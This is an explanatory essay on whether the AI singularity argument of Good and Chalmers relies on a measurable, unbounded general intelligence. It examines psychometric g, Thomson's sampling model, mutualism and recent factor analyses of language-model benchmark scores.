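# Whether the AI singularity rests on a coherent idea of general intelligence that can rise without limit

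## The singularity argument and what it assumes about intelligence

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines that can improve machines push machine intelligence far beyond the human level in a short time. The statistician I. J. Good called it an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and most writers now use the two terms interchangeably. For decades the idea appeared mainly in science fiction, internet forums and popular books, but researchers at AI companies now treat it as a practical question. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists self-improving AI as one of four routes from human-level machines to machines that outperform large organisations of people.

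Most of the dispute over the singularity is about whether it will happen and how fast, but the argument also assumes something about intelligence. Calling machines "more intelligent" than people, and later machines "far more intelligent" still, makes sense only if people and machines share some quantity that can be compared between them and can keep rising. This quantity is usually called general intelligence, meaning ability across a wide range of mental tasks rather than skill at one. AlphaGo has superhuman skill at the board game Go, but it does not have more general intelligence than its opponents. Someone could be quite sure that AI will keep improving and still doubt that "intelligence" is a single quantity that is increasing.

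### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good therefore called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He declined to guess what principles the later machines would work on, since people would not be designing them.

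That is nearly the whole argument, and a lot of its force comes from the definition. A machine that beats every person at every intellectual activity is more intelligent than every person on any sensible account of intelligence, so Good didn't need to say how to weigh one ability against another. But if that machine builds another that is better at proving theorems and worse at designing computer chips, the definition can't be used to decide whether the new machine is more intelligent, because it covers only comparisons between machines and people.

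Good had tried out the reasoning three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for a small further percentage of the cost, one at the level of the baby Newton or better. Its makers would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. This puts lizard, baby and Newton on a single scale of intelligence, with distance measured in money and the last step the cheapest. Good gave no argument for picturing intelligence this way, and most people who have written about the singularity since have pictured it the same way.

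### Chalmers's version in steps

The philosopher David Chalmers broke Good's paragraph into premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise fails. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, first named three levels. "AI" is machine intelligence at least equal to an average human's. "AI+" is greater than that of the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

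1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every line of the argument also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead.

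Chalmers gave two arguments that there will be AI. The first is that the brain is a machine which people will eventually be able to simulate closely. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should manage it faster. The step to AI+ relies on what he called extendible methods, which their users can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning is such a method because researchers can improve the learning algorithm and run it for longer, but human reproduction is not obviously one.

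The argument depends most on the step from AI+ to AI++, which comes from Good. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ system, AI₀ its maker, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. If every system in the chain can build a successor that exceeds it in intelligence by at least δ, the chain eventually reaches AI++. The justification for supposing this is the "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument.

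Chalmers acknowledged that the argument rests on a more basic assumption, that there is "such a thing as intelligence and that it can be compared ...". Without it, the terms AI+ and AI++ make no sense. He proceeded by supposing that some measure assigns a value of intelligence to any system, though he later restated the argument without the single measure.

### Intelligence explosions and speed explosions

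The word "singularity" has itself caused much confusion. Chalmers separated three uses. In the loose sense, it means ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, it means a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity, as a quantity does at a mathematical singularity. The moderate sense, which Chalmers took to be the core one, is an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who popularized the word, was mostly concerned with greater-than-human intelligence and the faster progress it would drive. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Genewein and colleagues note that people now use "Singularity" even for growth without a mathematical singularity.

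The strict sense appeals mostly because of a different idea, the speed explosion. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and machines as able as human engineers take over designing them. Two years later the machines run twice as fast, so they do two years' worth of design work in one year. The next doubling therefore takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. The total time never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are, because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in a 1996 essay that Chalmers quotes.

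A fuller model already existed. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting machines that do a scientist's work along with the people, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Investors spend money on artificial researchers at a steady rate *R*, which gives

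d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*.

Researchers make computing cheaper, and Solomonoff assumed that the growth rate of *x* is proportional to how many of them there are:

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*.

He set *A* at 0.1733, which yields the four-year doubling of his own day when *c* stays at 1. Combining the two equations gives

d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*.

Because of the square, a community twice the size grows about four times as fast once *c* is large. Each doubling therefore takes about half as long as the one before, and *c* reaches infinity at a finite date. If a year's spending at the starting prices buys as much capacity as the whole human community has (*R* = 1), this takes 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51.

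Neither story involves an increase in intelligence. Yudkowsky's machines think the same thoughts faster, and Solomonoff's community adds workers of the same ability. Solomonoff did suspect that one large machine would be much more productive than the same capacity split among separate minds, because its parts could share everything they know, but his equations leave this out. The economist Robin Hanson objected at once to Yudkowsky's idea on the mailing list where it was posted, writing that "Computer power does not equal smartness" (Hanson 1996, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*). Two years later, in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) agreed that the doubling series was an illustration of positive feedback rather than a plausible scenario, and that it ignored increases in intelligence as opposed to speed.

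Chalmers treated the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, and did not count extra speed alone as extra intelligence. He also imagined the two combined, with each generation of machines taking two years of its own subjective time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. If this could continue forever, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four years of ordinary time, though Chalmers noted that the laws of physics forbid it. The claim about speed is clear because we can count a machine's operations per second. It is much less clear what a machine would have to do to be 10% more intelligent.

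### What the argument asks of intelligence

Put together, Good's reasoning and Chalmers's steps ask four things of intelligence:

- One can rank systems by it, even when one system is a person and the other a machine built on quite different lines.
- Amounts of it mean something, so that one can call a gap large or small.
- A system with more of it is a better designer of intelligent systems.
- No ceiling lies close above the human level.

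Chalmers admitted that abilities which go together in people need not go together in machines. If each of two systems is better at different abilities, it is not obvious which ranks higher. The philosopher Daniel Dennett worried that any measure people devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously. That seems right, but it defends only the importance of the conclusion. It leaves open whether a human-centred measure would still rank machines sensibly once their abilities were outside the human range.

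The psychologist S. S. Stevens made the distinction between ordinal and ratio scales standard, beginning with *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). The finishing order of a footrace is on an ordinal scale, which shows who beat whom but not by how much. The distance each runner has covered after a minute is on a ratio scale. Zero metres means no distance at all, so it makes sense to say that one runner has gone twice as far as another.

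Fahrenheit and Celsius are interval scales rather than ratio scales, so we can use them to compare differences in temperature but not ratios. For example, 90°F is twice 45°F, but the same temperatures in Celsius are 32.2° and 7.2°, a ratio of more than four. *Measurement and Measurement Theory* uses temperature to show that a comparison is of little use to science if its truth depends on the choice of units. It is less clear that test scores are even interval scales. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a table of Stevens's examples that lists raw scores as "ordinal", along with the hardness of minerals, and standard scores, the kind that IQ tests report, as "interval" with a question mark.

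Chalmers's argument requires stronger kinds of measurement as it proceeds. AI+ means AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, so it requires only an ordering. AI++ requires more than an ordering because it compares the gap between machine and human with the gap between human and mouse. When Chalmers considered the objection that many steps of size δ might never add up to superintelligence, he proposed making δ a ratio and defining AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say a hundredfold. At 10% per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. This calculation is meaningful only if intelligence has a true zero and "a hundred times as much" does not change with the test. Chalmers conceded that if the argument succeeds on one measure, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure on which it fails, and he restricted it to measures that fit people's intuitive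 judgements of intelligence.

Recent modellers have mostly avoided the problem of how to measure intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper from August 2026, reports that they often track how efficiently an AI system uses computing power instead, a quantity that has a unit. The paper concludes that such models show an explosion in efficiency or in the supply of AI labour, and that an actual intelligence explosion has yet to be modelled.

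More intelligence might not bring proportionately more skill at building intelligent systems. Chalmers gives an example in which a 10% gain allows only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine is more intelligent than the last, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pressed this objection. Chalmers replied that his definitions already require every step to be at least a fixed minimum, δ, so the objection has to show that such steps are not always possible. He thought they probably were possible, since even the modest difference in intelligence between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. The example is suggestive, but it compares two humans, and the argument needs the pattern to hold among machines far more intelligent than Turing.

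### Three readings of "without limit"

The remaining requirement is that no ceiling is close, and this is the one people most often misunderstand each other about. "Intelligence can rise without limit" may mean that intelligence could become infinite, that for any level of intelligence a higher one is possible, or only that the ceiling is far above human level.

Hardly anyone defends the idea that intelligence will become infinite. Objections to it therefore apply to almost no one's view, though enthusiasts who draw growth curves going straight up invite them. Solomonoff, discussing his own equations, said that infinities in science usually mark the point where equations stop being valid, and he settled for hundredfold growth in the 11 years that his preferred figures gave him. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doubts that anyone working in the field expects a literal infinity. Genewein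 and colleagues, citing the philosopher David Thorstad, call even the sustained growth that would lead to an infinity a strong assumption.

The claim that intelligence has no ceiling is weaker than the claim that it becomes infinite at some date. Intelligence might be like the whole numbers, which have no largest member but are all finite. In one equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, capability grows as the exponential of an exponential, which eventually outpaces every exponential curve but is still finite at every date. Endless improvement also doesn't show that there is no ceiling. The sequence ½, ¾, ⅞, … rises forever but never passes 1. McDermott's shrinking steps behave in the same way, so even if every machine can build a better one, their intelligence may never pass a low ceiling.

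Good's and Chalmers's arguments require only that any ceiling on intelligence be far above the human level. Chalmers pointed out that the steps need not continue forever, since a hundred would do if they were enough to reach superintelligence. Good's claim was similarly modest. In 1962 he thought it "odds on" that a particular low "ceiling" did not exist, one that would confine machines to retrieving information, translating and writing music that gifted people would find uninspired. By an "explosive" development he meant one far faster than any seen before in science. Genewein and colleagues go further and describe a continuum of intelligence with a theoretical endpoint that no computer can reach. They think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts collectives of AI systems, and they say that superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

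The case for a distant upper limit on intelligence is fairly good. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach that limit. Good had suggested some reasons why people are not cleverer: neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise, and a larger head would make us top-heavy. Machines have no skulls or cells to limit them in these ways. This reasoning supports the claim that intelligence can exceed ours, but not a claim about how far, because "far above" describes a distance and a ranking gives only an order.

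## The general factor in human test scores

The closest scientific counterpart to the quantity Good and Chalmers had in mind comes from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even ones that seem unrelated. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at arithmetic and shape puzzles. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. The general factor, or *g*, is the single dimension that best summarises it, and a person's position on it is the only scientific sense in which they have an amount of general intelligence.

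### Spearman's schoolchildren

The English psychologist Charles Spearman found the pattern by comparing children's school results with how finely they could tell apart musical notes, shades of grey and weights. He measured the link between each pair with a correlation, a number that is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, gave these figures for a preparatory school, where "pitch" means telling two notes apart:

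| | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, but their regularity struck Spearman most. If two subjects correlate only because both depend on one common cause, the correlation between them equals the product of their correlations with that cause. So if classics depends on the cause a little more than French does, classics should correlate more strongly than French with every other subject, and by the same ratio each time. In the table, the ratios are 1.16 for English, 1.04 for maths, 1.02 for pitch and 1.11 for music.

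Spearman concluded that different mental activities correlate only because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets allow for more than one cause, and much of the later debate has been about whether there is more than one. After correcting for measurement error, he estimated that general intelligence correlates at 0.99 with classics, 0.94 with pitch, 0.70 with music and 0.44 with judging weights. A correlation of 0.99 would make marks in Latin and Greek a near-perfect measure of general intelligence, which is a reason to doubt figures from one small school. His main correlation came from only 22 pupils, and he wrote that the general law needed far more evidence.

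Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that researchers have replicated the positive correlations across many sets of tests and many populations. But one common factor does not explain all of the correlation. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, a critic of *g*, recounts in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that tests in larger and more varied data sets still correlated after researchers subtracted the common factor. Psychologists responded by adding smaller factors and keeping *g* as the largest.

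### How a general factor comes out of the correlations

Suppose a large group of people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, shape puzzles and memory for digits, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. If we rescale the scores so that each test has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the four tests have a total variance of 4. (Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how spread out scores are.) The first principal component is the weighted sum of the four scores that captures as much of this total as possible. The squares of its weights must add up to 1, since otherwise bigger weights alone would increase its variance.

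No test is special here, so each gets a weight of ½. The variance of the sum is a quarter of the four variances plus the twelve correlations (six pairs, each counted twice):

(4 + 12 × 0.5)/4 = 2.5.

The first component therefore accounts for 2.5/4 = 62.5% of the variance, and the other three account for 12.5% each. If the tests were uncorrelated, each component would account for 25%.

Some of that 62.5% is variance specific to the individual tests. For *n* tests that all correlate at *r*, the first component's share is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, which falls towards *r* as *n* grows. With a hundred tests correlating at 0.5, it is 50.5%. Factor analysis in the strict sense separates the shared variance from the rest. In this example, the common factor accounts for 50% of the variance and correlates with each test at 0.71.

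The same calculation on Spearman's table gives a first component that accounts for about 68% of the variance. For modern intelligence tests, Krakauer and *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* both put the usual share at 40–60%, while Shalizi thought a third was more typical. Either way, a large part of the differences between people on any given test has nothing to do with *g*.

Extracting a general factor from test scores adds little to the discovery that the scores correlate, and it doesn't explain why they do. If all the correlations in a table are positive, the first component must give every test a positive weight. Shalizi generated tables of random positive correlations between five imaginary tests, and on average a single factor described 47% of the variance. He also analysed ten attributes of different models of car. The leading factor rose with price, engine size,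 weight, length and nearly everything else except fuel economy, so it roughly measured the size of the car.

### Thomson's many small abilities

The most obvious explanation is that people have a general capacity that affects all their scores. *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"* (Marsman and Rhemtulla, 2022) describes general intelligence, on this account, as a stable trait that nobody can observe directly but that gives rise to test scores. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued from 1916 onwards that the scores would look the same without any such trait. His fullest statement of the argument is in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability* (Thomson, 1951).

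In a hypothetical case, a mind contains 1,000 small abilities, which Thomson called bonds, and a person's level of one bond is unrelated to their level of any other. Each test uses 500 bonds chosen at random, and a person's score is the sum of their levels on those bonds. Two tests will share about 250 bonds. Their correlation is the number of shared bonds divided by the number each test uses, so it is about 250/500 = 0.5. (If the tests use different fractions of the bonds, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the correlation is about √(*p*₁*p*₂).) The overlap varies by chance, but most of the correlations will be between 0.47 and 0.53. Four such tests therefore give almost the same table as the example above, and the first component accounts for about 62.5% of the variance.

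The bonds that happen to enter every test are not the common cause of the correlations. About 62 of the 1,000 bonds enter all four tests, but with ten tests only about one enters them all, and the correlations are still 0.5.

Thomson's model also reproduces the regular ratios that impressed Spearman. Constant ratios mean that for any four tests *r*₁₃*r*₂₄ − *r*₁₄*r*₂₃ = 0, where *r*₁₃ is the correlation between tests 1 and 3. Thomson imagined a mind with only six bonds and worked out every way in which four tests could draw on five, four, three and two of them. The difference averaged exactly zero, with a variance of 0.040. When he doubled both the number of bonds in the mind and the number each test used, the variance fell to 0.018. A real mind presumably has vastly more bonds, so the differences would be very close to zero. He concluded that a single dominant factor indicates that the mind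 has hardly any fixed structure, since its parts can combine freely for almost any task.

Shalizi simulated a less tidy version. He gave 1,000 people 2,766 independent abilities and eleven tests that drew on different numbers of them. One factor described 48% of the variance in his first run and 29% on average over 1,000 runs. He said this shows that factor analysis is poor evidence for *g*, not that *g* is unreal. He also acknowledged that the simulated scores pass a standard statistical check for having only one factor, while real intelligence tests fail it, so real minds must have some structure that random sampling leaves out.

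Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary fitted modern versions of both models to data and reported in *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) that the two are "statistically indistinguishable", though they describe the brain very differently. Shalizi likewise noted in *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) that correlations can't show which model is right.

Defenders of Spearman have a good answer to some of this. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, points out that each of Thomson's bonds can help with any test, and therefore calls them "general intelligence sliced and diced into pieces". On this view, Thomson assumed general ability and then rediscovered it. Tredoux adds that hard problems need many steps in the right order, which independent bonds can't supply without something to organise them. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*,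 discuss other critics' objections that some very narrow tests measure *g* well and that some closely related tests, such as repeating digits forwards and backwards, correlate only modestly. Van der Maas and colleagues are unsure how solid those findings are.

Tredoux is right that Thomson didn't abolish general ability. Thomson called *g* an index of "the span of the whole mind". But it matters a lot to the singularity argument whether *g* is one capacity or a count of many. If one capacity lies behind every test, a designer who improves it raises scores on all of them. In the 1,000-bond mind, raising one bond by a standard deviation (the square root of the variance, and the usual unit for distance from the mean) raises scores on half of the tests by about 0.045 standard deviations and leaves the other half unchanged. To make such a mind generally more intelligent, a designer would have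 to improve hundreds of separate abilities, or find a change that improves them all at once.

### Process overlap and mutualism

Process overlap theory, from the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway, is a more realistic relative of Thomson's model. It replaces random sampling from one pool with two kinds of process. Executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and controlling attention, are needed for many kinds of test, while specialised processes are needed for only one kind, such as verbal or spatial tests. Scores correlate because tests share the executive processes. There is still no single general ability, but some processes are needed for many more tests than others, a structure that Thomson's model lacks.

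Mutualism explains the correlations by development. A child with a good vocabulary learns more from explanations, and a child who reasons well picks up words faster, so abilities that began independently come to rise together. Van der Maas and colleagues borrowed the mathematics from models of species that help each other to grow:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

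Here *x*ᵢ is the level of one ability, *a*ᵢ is how fast it grows, *K*ᵢ is the level it would reach without help, and *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps it. Growth stops when *x*ᵢ equals *K*ᵢ plus the total help from the other abilities, Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ. In the simulations the *K*s are unrelated to one another, so nobody starts with a general advantage, but the final abilities all correlate positively.

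Even quite weak help between abilities can produce the correlations in the worked example's table. With four abilities whose *K*s vary independently and by equal amounts, setting every *M*ᵢⱼ to 0.16 makes each pair of finished abilities correlate at 0.5. This gives the table a third explanation. A designer who raised the *K* of one ability by a point would raise that ability by about 1.13 points and each of the others by about 0.27, so improvement would spread, but unevenly.

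The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that *g* is already stable at age three, whereas mutualism implies that the correlations should build up through childhood. Van der Maas and Kan replied that one of his main premises was mistaken. The explanations may all be partly true, as van der Maas and colleagues suggest, since tests can share processes that have also helped one another develop.

### Is *g* a real capacity?

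The case for *g* rests on more than the large share of variance that one factor describes. After surveying a very large number of factor studies, the psychologist John Carroll arranged human abilities in a hierarchy, with narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge above them, and *g* at the top. The hierarchy has a single top because the broad abilities correlate with one another. Krakauer also cites work by Wendy Johnson and colleagues in which separately designed sets of tests gave general factors that correlated above 0.95. Researchers have also found a general factor in mice.

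Carroll's hierarchy and Johnson's result show that *g* doesn't merely reflect which tests a psychologist chose. They are weaker evidence that *g* is a single cause. In the 1,000-bond model, the totals from two different sets of twenty tests correlate at about 0.95, because the tests in each set together draw on almost all the bonds. Any two broad samples of abilities will therefore give much the same summary, whether or not a single capacity underlies them.

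People with higher *g* also tend to do better at school and work, earn more and live longer. These correlations show that *g* is worth measuring, and they would be hard to explain if it were a meaningless artefact of the tests. However, an index can predict outcomes without causing them. Shalizi accepted for the sake of argument that IQ predicts success, and suggested that a score combining IQ, physical fitness and good looks would probably predict it even better, though nobody would think such a score measured a single capacity.

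Van der Maas and colleagues illustrate the difference between a cause and a summary with thermometers and economic indexes. Temperature causes the readings on thermometers. An economic index summarises how companies are doing but doesn't cause it. Krakauer calls the summary of test scores "psychometric *g*" and their supposed cause "psychological *g*". Psychometric *g* is about as well established as anything in psychology. Researchers have proposed that psychological *g* is mental energy, the speed or efficiency of the brain, or a particular network of brain regions, but after more than a century they still don't agree on any of these.

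### What *g* cannot supply

Even if *g* were a single capacity, it would not be enough for the singularity argument, because it describes how people differ from one another. If everyone had the same abilities, test scores would not correlate and there would be no *g*, but people would be no less intelligent. Van der Maas and colleagues give the example of chess. Someone might know that practice explains most of the difference between good and bad players without knowing how anyone plays the game.

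For the same reason, *g* is specific to the population in which it is measured. Thomson showed that selecting people by their abilities changes the correlations between tests, and that some kinds of selection create new factors. Good's scale, which runs from lizard to baby to Newton, extends far beyond any population in which psychologists have measured *g*.

A machine can be outside it too. If a computer took the same four tests and was exactly average at vocabulary, arithmetic and shape puzzles but scored 40 standard deviations above the human mean at repeating lists of digits, which is trivial for a computer, its four scores would add up to 40. Among people, the standard deviation of that sum is √10, or about 3.16, so the computer would be 12.6 standard deviations above average on the general factor, which is an IQ of about 290 on the usual scale. The weights make sense for people because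 a person with an extraordinary score on one test usually does well on the others, but that reason doesn't apply to the computer.

IQ scores are easy to misread because they measure rank. Test makers give a test to a large sample of people, rank the results and convert each rank into a score, so that the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 130 means a better result than about 98% of people of the same age. The best scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 1,000 is 60 standard deviations above the mean, and on a bell curve only about one person in 10⁷⁸⁴ would score that high. No population will ever be large enough for someone to hold that rank, so an IQ of 1,000 has no defined meaning.

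"Twice as intelligent" has no meaning on this scale either, because IQ, like Fahrenheit, has an arbitrary zero. An IQ of zero is just the point 6⅔ standard deviations below the mean, so a person with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70. Thomson called the use of the standard deviation as a unit "in a sense a confession of ignorance". Raw scores don't solve the problem, because someone who gets twice as many answers right as another person on an easy test may get ten times as many right on a hard one.

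A good reply to this is that a quantity can exist before anyone has a good scale for it. People knew that some things were hotter than others long before they could say by how much, and the early thermometers had arbitrary zeros and units. Lord Kelvin did not propose an absolute scale until 1848. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that a factor analysis of readings from many mediocre thermometers in different places would recover temperature.

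So the lack of a proper scale is no reason to think that general intelligence is unreal. But Kelvin could propose an absolute scale because he had a theory of heat to base it on, and there is no comparable theory of *g*. Thomson's account would supply a natural scale, since a mind could have no bonds, or twice as many as another, but nobody knows what to count as a bond. Thermometers also have to agree with one another outside the range in which people first used them. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, and physicists trust other instruments below that point partly because those instruments agree with mercury above it. Mental tests would likewise have to give consistent results for machines, and researchers have begun to look for such consistency by running factor analyses on the scores of AI models.

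## Whether AI systems have a general factor

When researchers run a factor analysis on AI, the test-takers are AI models and the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. Most of the models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. If the models' scores form a positive manifold, the analysis produces a general factor by the same arithmetic as it does for people.

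In a 2024 study that Krakauer summarises, Ilić and Gignac compared 591 language models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance, a larger share than is usual in human intelligence tests. They called the factor "artificial general achievement" rather than intelligence because they thought it resembled what psychologists call crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill. They found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

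If a child fails a chemistry test, we don't take it as a sign of low intelligence when we know the child has never studied chemistry, but we usually don't know what an AI model's training data covered. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, argue that a benchmark score always mixes ability with exposure to the material. A model may fail because it lacks the ability or because its training data left the subject out, and it may succeed only because the answers were in the data.

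However, the finding that models lacked fluid intelligence was about the models of 2024. Subasioglu and Subasioglu note that models which had mastered the previous version of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed to defeat memorisation, scored in the low single digits on the new one. In September 2026, Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* listed ARC-AGI-2 scores of 95% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 90% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

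A 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues instead found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict with Ilić's result partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human ability, but nobody has yet done the same for AI.

### A strong factor that may be weakening

Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, because early models were never tested on the newer benchmarks and developers stop reporting results on the older ones. Krakauer therefore limited the main analysis to five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (writing code) and GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science). Only 19 models had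 scores on all five.

The first component accounted for 90% of the variance and the second for 7%. The first weighted all five benchmarks nearly equally, so it is close to an average of them. A 90% share implies a typical correlation of about 0.88 between benchmarks, higher than any in Spearman's table of school subjects.

Much of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. In a collection of laptops from each year since 1995, battery life, screen sharpness and storage would correlate strongly, but only because manufacturers kept improving all three. Krakauer tried to remove this effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model fell above or below the line. Release date alone explained between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. After the trend was removed, every pair of benchmarks still correlated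 positively, at 0.71 on average, and the first component accounted for 77% of the remaining variance.

So release dates don't fully explain the general factor. Spending could still explain part of it, since companies release large, expensive models and small, cheap ones in the same month, and the expensive ones are usually better at everything.

Krakauer's most striking claim is that the factor rose and then fell. On four benchmarks (the same five without GPQA Diamond), the first component's share changed like this:

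| Period | Models | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

In the period with the highest share, the companies were all taking much the same approach, building larger models and training them on more data. The last period begins with the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. In Krakauer's interpretation, the companies' models had begun to specialise. A second component seemed to separate benchmarks that reward long reasoning from those that reward broad recall.

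The 64% figure is weak evidence. If four models had completely random scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still account for a little over 60% of the variance on average, because four points can't spread out in many directions. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. When he compared the real scores with shuffled ones, the first component was stronger than chance in both middle periods, but the second never was.

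The earlier part of the fall is better supported. On all five benchmarks, the share dropped from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, with seven models in each period. Krakauer argues that the models really did diverge, because each period lasts only a few months and so has hardly any time trend to inflate the correlations.

But the same drop could happen even if models were not specialising. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability and something specific to the benchmark, and that every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.9. The first component of five benchmarks then accounts for 92% of the variance. If the standard deviation of general ability is half as large in the next set of models, and nothing else changes, the correlations fall to 0.69 and the first component's share to 75%. Models bunch together when several companies catch up with the leader, and when scores approach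 100%, as they had begun to do on some of these benchmarks. Thomson's point about selecting people by ability applies here too.

Krakauer also subtracted the general factor and took the negative correlations that remained as evidence of trade-offs, in which a model gains at one kind of task at the expense of another. The remaining correlations averaged −0.24, but they would average about −0.25 whatever the models were like, because when the first component is close to a plain average of five scores, subtracting it leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero for each model. The individual correlations are more informative. MATH still correlated positively with GPQA Diamond (0.59), as did GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53), while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond had a strong negative correlation (−0.80). This suggests that hard reasoning and routine execution are somewhat separate abilities in these models,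 much as psychologists place broad abilities below *g*.

### Merging benchmarks into one scale

Once the best models all score above 90% on a benchmark, it no longer separates them, and researchers replace it with a harder one that older models were never tested on. The research group Epoch AI deals with this by estimating a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from whichever benchmarks the model was tested on. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

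Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows a technique from educational testing called item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Every model has a capability *C*, and every benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI (the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2) both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so raising a model's capability from 140 to 150 raises its expected score from 39% to 59%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same increase in capability raises it from 25% to 72%.

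The merging depends on models that were tested on more than one benchmark. Suppose an old model scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a harder one, and both have a slope of 0.1. By the formula, the model is 10 points above the easy benchmark and 10 points below the harder one, so the two benchmarks are 20 points apart. A newer model that was never tested on the easy benchmark scores 73% on the harder one, so it is 10 points above the harder benchmark and 20 points above the old model.

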